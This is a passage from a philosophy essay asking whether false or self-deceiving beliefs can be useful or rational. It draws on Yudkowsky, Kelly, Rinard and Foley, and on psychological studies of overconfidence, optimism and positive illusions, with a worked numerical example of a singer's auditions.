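Yudkowsky's objection is mainly to the second step. In *Ethical Injunctions* he accepts that many people have been better off for believing something false, but he doubts that anyone could have known this beforehand. The harm a false belief does depends on the truth, so someone who doesn't know the truth can't estimate the harm. A liar knows the truth and can watch for the lie becoming dangerous, but people who deceive themselves can't. Yudkowsky's example is someone who finds a lump and prays instead of going to a doctor. He doubts that people who recommend religion as a comfort against the fear of death have ever considered this risk.

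To find out whether a false belief would be harmless, a would-be self-deceiver has to investigate the facts, but then they will know the belief is false, which makes it hard to hold. If they don't investigate, they might manage to believe it, but they won't know whether it is safe.

Yudkowsky considers one case in which deceiving yourself looks sensible. Someone hiding Jews in their basement might try to convince themselves that nobody is there before speaking to a Gestapo officer. But he thinks this person still knows the truth and is only acting out an imaginary self for the officer. That is closer to following a rule than to having a false belief.

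In *Belief in Self-Deception*, he describes asking a woman whether people should believe in God even if God does not exist and they know it. She hesitated for a long time. He later suspected that she had trouble imagining how a world with God would differ from one without, because she was thinking only about her belief. Even if he misread her, people who value a belief for its effects may stop thinking about what the world would be like if the belief were false, and so overlook the harm it could do.

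But the argument proves less than Yudkowsky thinks, because people can know that a kind of false belief usually helps without knowing the truth in their own case. Suppose a coach's records show that runners who slightly overrate themselves win more races than equally fast runners who don't. A runner could learn this without knowing how good she is. Moore's argument for keeping promises has the same form. The runner does need a record long enough to include rare disasters, which is Yudkowsky's point about the lump.

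She also still has the problem with the fourth step, unless someone else keeps track of the truth for her. If her coach has an accurate estimate and decides when she should stop racing on a bad knee, her confidence can do less damage. But she then depends on the coach's judgement and honesty, and most people who deceive themselves have nobody to do this for them.

*Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (Willoughby, 2022) lists several less dramatic reasons to believe what the evidence supports. Accurate beliefs help with almost everything people do, and nobody can tell which will matter later. Even knowing the state drink of Delaware might one day win someone a million dollars on a quiz show. People who want others to trust their judgement have to deserve that trust. And someone in the habit of ignoring evidence may be unable to follow it when the stakes are high. An estimate of the harm one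 false belief will do should include its effect on that habit.

### When confidence helps to bring success

Yudkowsky's argument is weakest when believing something makes it more likely to be true. In the simplest case, a singer might have an 80% chance of getting a part if she is 80% confident, but only a 20% chance if she is 20% confident. She would be accurate either way, so she can prefer confidence without believing anything false.

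Philosophers disagree about whether it is epistemically rational to hold a self-fulfilling belief before it has come true. In *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, Marxen quotes the philosopher James Joyce as saying that wishful thinking can be legitimate when it makes itself true. Marxen replies with an example. You have good evidence that you will use your toothbrush again, since you won't replace it for another month. If you became convinced that you would never use it again, you would throw it away, and your belief would be true. But it still seems irrational to believe now that you have used it for the last time.

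Marxen explains this with the principle that if it is rational to believe something, it is rational to act as if it is probably true. If the belief about the toothbrush were rational, you could reasonably buy a new one tonight, even though you will almost certainly keep using the old one. Similarly, if the singer is habitually gloomy and will probably still be gloomy on the day, her chance of getting the part is low. She would be foolish to resign from her job tonight, even though she would probably get the part if she believed in herself.

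Marxen seems right about the gloomy singer. But once the singer is confident and knows how confidence helps her, her evidence supports expecting to succeed. So she has a practical reason to try to become confident, and until she is, she won't have evidence that she will succeed.

More often, confidence improves a person's chance of success, but not by enough to make the confidence accurate. The economists Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite studied this case in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (2004). In their model, a person repeatedly decides whether to attempt something risky. Their chance of success depends partly on their confidence, which depends on the success rate they remember. They may forget some of their failures or put them down to bad luck, and they don't correct for this. The bias improves their performance, but it also leads them to attempt things that aren't worth attempting.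 Compte and Postlewaite show that some bias can leave a person better off than none.

For example, suppose the singer learns of 100 auditions a year. Each part is worth £100 to her, and the costs of attending, in travel and lost wages, are spread evenly from nothing to £100. She goes whenever she thinks the expected value is more than the cost, so if she thinks she has a 60% chance of getting the part, she attends every audition that costs less than £60. If her confidence is accurate, she has a 50% chance and believes so. Each extra 10 percentage points of confidence raises her real chance by 2 points.

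| Chance she thinks she has | Chance she really has | Auditions attended | Parts won | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 25.0 | £1,250 |
| 60% | 52% | 60 | 31.2 | £1,320 |
| 70% | 54% | 70 | 37.8 | £1,330 |
| 90% | 58% | 90 | 52.2 | £1,170 |

A little overconfidence helps because the mistakes it causes are small. If she puts her chance at 60%, she sings better at the 50 auditions she would have attended anyway and wins one more part, worth £100. She also attends ten auditions that she should have skipped, but they cost £55 on average and bring in £52, so she loses only £30 on them. If she puts her chance at 90%, she gains £400 from singing better but attends 40 auditions that she should have skipped, losing £480 on them. In this example, overconfidence is harmful once she puts her chance above about 83%.

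No rule about which auditions to attend could have the same effect, because the benefit comes from how the singer sings when she believes in herself. If she knew that her chance was 50% and made herself attend every audition costing less than £70, she would gain only £1,050.

But the false belief can be much more useful if a rule stops her from acting on it. Suppose she is 90% confident, and her agent, who knows that her real chance is 58%, has persuaded her never to attend an audition that costs more than £58. She then wins about 34 parts and gains £1,682, more than in any row of the table. The rule will look like a mistake to her, because whenever an audition costs £70, she will think she is giving up £20 by skipping it.

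The example also assumes that she can choose how much to overrate herself, and that her confidence affects only her auditions. If overconfidence leads her to give up her job, she could lose far more than she gains. If confidence did not improve her singing, thinking that she had a 70% chance would cost her £200 a year.

### Can usefulness make a belief rational?

In Foley's example, which Gava quotes, a mad scientist will blow up the earth unless you believe something false. Everyone in this debate can accept that you should try to believe it. They disagree about whether the belief would then be rational or just an irrational belief that you had good reason to acquire.

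Foley thinks it can be rational, all things considered, to believe something for its benefits, even when the evidence is against it. He admits that people may be unable to do this directly. Suppose a philanthropist offers you a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat, and can tell whether you really believe it. You probably can't believe it while you think the evidence is against it. You would have to do it indirectly, for instance by having a hypnotist arrange for you to see only misleading evidence. Foley thinks such projects are usually a bad idea, because false beliefs interfere with people's other goals.

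Kelly argues that usefulness never makes a belief rational, because a reason can make a belief rational only if the person holds the belief for that reason, and people can't believe something because believing it would be useful. Kelly accepts that usefulness can make it rational to try to acquire a belief. Parfit draws a similar distinction between taking a drug and what the father does under its influence.

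Kelly tests what a belief rests on by asking what would make the person give it up. Suppose someone tells you that Smith has won the lottery. You visit Smith, find him living in a mansion, and realise that he has been rich for years. He then tells you that the lottery story is false, but you still believe he is rich. The story led you to the belief, but the mansion supports it. In the same way, the agnostic's belief in God came from her wish to benefit from believing, but it survived when the benefit disappeared, so it did not rest on that wish.

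Kelly adds that people often acquire useful beliefs honestly. If someone offers you money to believe that the lights are on in your office, you can go and turn them on. A parent who is too worried to sleep can call to check that their child has arrived. These people want a particular belief and take steps to get it, but they end up believing what their evidence supports.

Even a perfectly rational believer can choose which questions to investigate based on what they wish were true. Kelly suggests that they could look further into bad news but not good news, and would end up with more comforting beliefs. The benefit is limited, however. Suppose someone has 100 worries, each with a 50% chance that all is well, and can ask any number of friends, whose answers are independent and right 75% of the time. After asking one friend about each worry, they will be 75% confident that all is well in 50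 cases and 25% confident in the other 50. If they keep asking about each worry in the second group until they are 75% confident that all is well, they will reach that confidence in about 17 cases and become almost certain of the worst in the other 33. They will then have 67 comforting beliefs instead of 50, but their average confidence that all is well will still be 50%.

*Practical Reasons for Belief* (2011), a set of seminar notes, objects that Kelly's evidence is mostly about how human minds happen to work, but Kelly concludes that beliefs can never rest on their usefulness. The notes also point out that Foley uses the same facts to defend the opposite view. People seldom mention a belief's benefits when they discuss whether to hold it. Foley argues that this is because the benefits don't persuade anyone, and because the most useful belief is nearly always the one the evidence supports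 anyway.

Rinard (2017) argues in *No Exception for Belief* that beliefs should be judged by the same standard as actions. Suppose a machine has three buttons. One takes you to a rainforest in Costa Rica, one plays your favourite guitar music, and one makes you believe in an afterlife, although your evidence is strongly against it. You have read that all three make people happier. Most people would say that it is rational to go to the rainforest and listen to the music, but not to believe in the afterlife. Rinard argues that the same test should apply to all three. In a later paper, Rinard says that you should answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?"

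Rinard can still explain why evidence usually matters. True beliefs are normally the most useful. Someone who wants to attend a talk, for example, needs to know when and where it is. Rinard compares people who always follow their evidence to singers who always sing in tune. Singing in tune is nearly always right, but not when a tyrant will torture the singer for it.

In reply to Kelly, Rinard gives examples of people who seem to believe things because of the benefits. Some religious people say they believe because it gives their lives meaning. The philosopher Roger White recalls deciding as a child that there were no monsters under the bed because life would be easier that way. Kelly could ask whether these people would change their minds if the benefits stopped. Some of them might, so it is risky to say that nobody can believe for such a reason. But White may have known that there were no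 monsters.

Rinard also objects to the compromise view that a belief can be rational in one sense and irrational in another. On that view, someone whose most useful belief goes against the evidence will be irrational in some sense whatever they do, and they have no single ideal of rationality to aim at. That is uncomfortable, but it may describe their situation accurately. The demon's victim has a reason to believe a falsehood and strong evidence against it, and would still have both even if we called only one of them rational.

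A more serious problem for Rinard is how believers would check their own beliefs. Rinard considers a version of the view on which a belief is rational if it would be rational to think that no alternative would serve your goals better. The rationality of each belief then depends on the rationality of a further one. Rinard accepts this circle, and points out that if you believe something and also believe that you would be better off without that belief, at least one of the two is still irrational. But the fourth step fails here again, because the circle alone would not rule out a pair of false beliefs that support each other, such as that prayer will cure a lump and that believing this is good for you.

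Some philosophers instead try to explain why people should follow evidence by saying that doing so is generally useful. Worsnip, in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, argues that this can't explain why people have reason to believe things they will never have any use for, as in the case of Bertrand Russell's left-handedness. Defenders might say that because following evidence is a good rule, people should follow it every time. Worsnip answers, much as Alexander does about rules for action, that a rule's general usefulness gives you no reason to follow it when doing so clearly won't serve your goals.

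Willoughby accepts that usefulness doesn't give people a reason to follow the evidence in every case, and compares accurate belief to health. Health helps with so many goals that people have a stable reason to look after it, even if they don't value it for its own sake. This seems to explain well why self-deception is usually a mistake, but it doesn't explain Worsnip's cases unless the beliefs in them might one day be useful.

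*Varieties of Evidentialism* (2025) distinguishes the view that only evidence, not usefulness, gives reasons for belief from other views called "evidentialism", such as theories of what makes a belief justified. Kelly seems right that a belief's usefulness is no evidence that it is true. An offer of a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat, for example, is no evidence that it is flat. Rinard is right that people can still have good reason to want the belief. Whichever of them is right about the word "rational", someone deciding whether to press the third button has to estimate how the belief will affect them over the years, including what it will lead them to overlook.

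### Does optimism help?

In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown claimed that certain false beliefs are a normal part of mental health. Their review, *Illusion and Well-Being*, described how people rate themselves too highly, exaggerate how much control they have, and are too optimistic about their future. They argued that these positive illusions help people to be happy, care about others, and do productive work. Before then, psychologists had mostly assumed that healthy people see themselves accurately.

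Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes the philosopher Miriam McCormick's view that people may believe against the evidence when believing the truth would have bad consequences. Her examples include AIDS patients who did not accept that they had a short time to live, and who lived longer than those who did. Their hope may have helped them, but this is difficult to test, because patients who were less ill may have found it easier to be hopeful and would have lived longer whatever they believed.

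A 2019 meta-analysis by Michael Dufner and colleagues, *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, covered 299 samples and 126,916 people. People with unrealistically positive views of themselves tended to be more satisfied with their lives and less depressed. In studies that followed people over time, such views also predicted later improvements in well-being, which makes it less likely that well-being was simply producing the high opinions. People who overrated themselves made a good first impression, but the advantage disappeared once others knew them well. Those who overrated qualities such as their intelligence struck others as more capable but less warm.

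Such studies have trouble separating the effects of a high opinion of oneself from those of a false one. Suppose two people both think they would score 120 on a reasoning test, but one scores 120 and the other 105. If they are equally happy, their happiness goes with thinking well of themselves, and the second person's mistake adds nothing. Also in 2019, Sarah Humberg and colleagues compared self-ratings with tests of reasoning and vocabulary in five studies with 2,823 people. On most measures, people's adjustment depended mainly on how highly they rated themselves, not on how far they overrated themselves. The researchers also found little support for the idea that a slight overestimate is best. This counts against extending the singer's example to life in general, though her gains were in performance, not happiness. Also, the person who scores 105 can't have such a high opinion of their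 reasoning without being wrong.

In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (2015), Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore tested whether optimism improves performance. They first found that participants thought someone should be more optimistic when carrying out a decision than when making it, and expected optimism to help most when a person's own actions had a large influence on the result. This is sensible advice, similar to what the singer's agent would give.

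The researchers then made some participants more optimistic than others before giving them a task, such as searching crowded pictures for the cartoon character Waldo. Other people predicted how much the optimism would help. The optimists kept trying longer, but optimism did not improve their performance as much as people had predicted. In two more experiments, participants still overestimated the link between optimism and performance, even when the questions did not focus only on optimism.

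These tasks were short, so the results don't show that confidence is useless to a singer or an athlete, and it may help more when nerves are the main obstacle. But they suggest that people who deceive themselves to perform better will often overestimate the gain. If optimism mainly makes people persist, its value depends on whether persisting is wise. A novelist with twenty rejections can also decide to write one more book without overrating her chances.

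In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether evolution could have favoured any false beliefs for the good they did. Most false beliefs don't qualify, because they either come from illness or injury or are ordinary mistakes by a mind that works well enough most of the time.

McKay and Dennett also excluded cases in which acting cautiously would work as well as a false belief. Suppose that 5% of the long thin shapes on a forest path are snakes, and that jumping back does 1 unit of harm while a bite does 100. A walker who correctly thinks there is a 5% chance of a snake will jump, because the expected harm of not jumping is 5. The walker doesn't need to believe that every stick is a snake, just as Ann doesn't need to believe that every late-night offer is a swindle.

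McKay and Dennett thought that only positive illusions, of the candidates they examined, passed all their tests. They relied partly on evidence that such illusions are good for people's health and help them persevere, but the later studies make some of those benefits look smaller or harder to attribute to false belief. Evolution also favours whatever leads to more descendants, and a belief that did this for people's ancestors need not help anyone now to get what they want.
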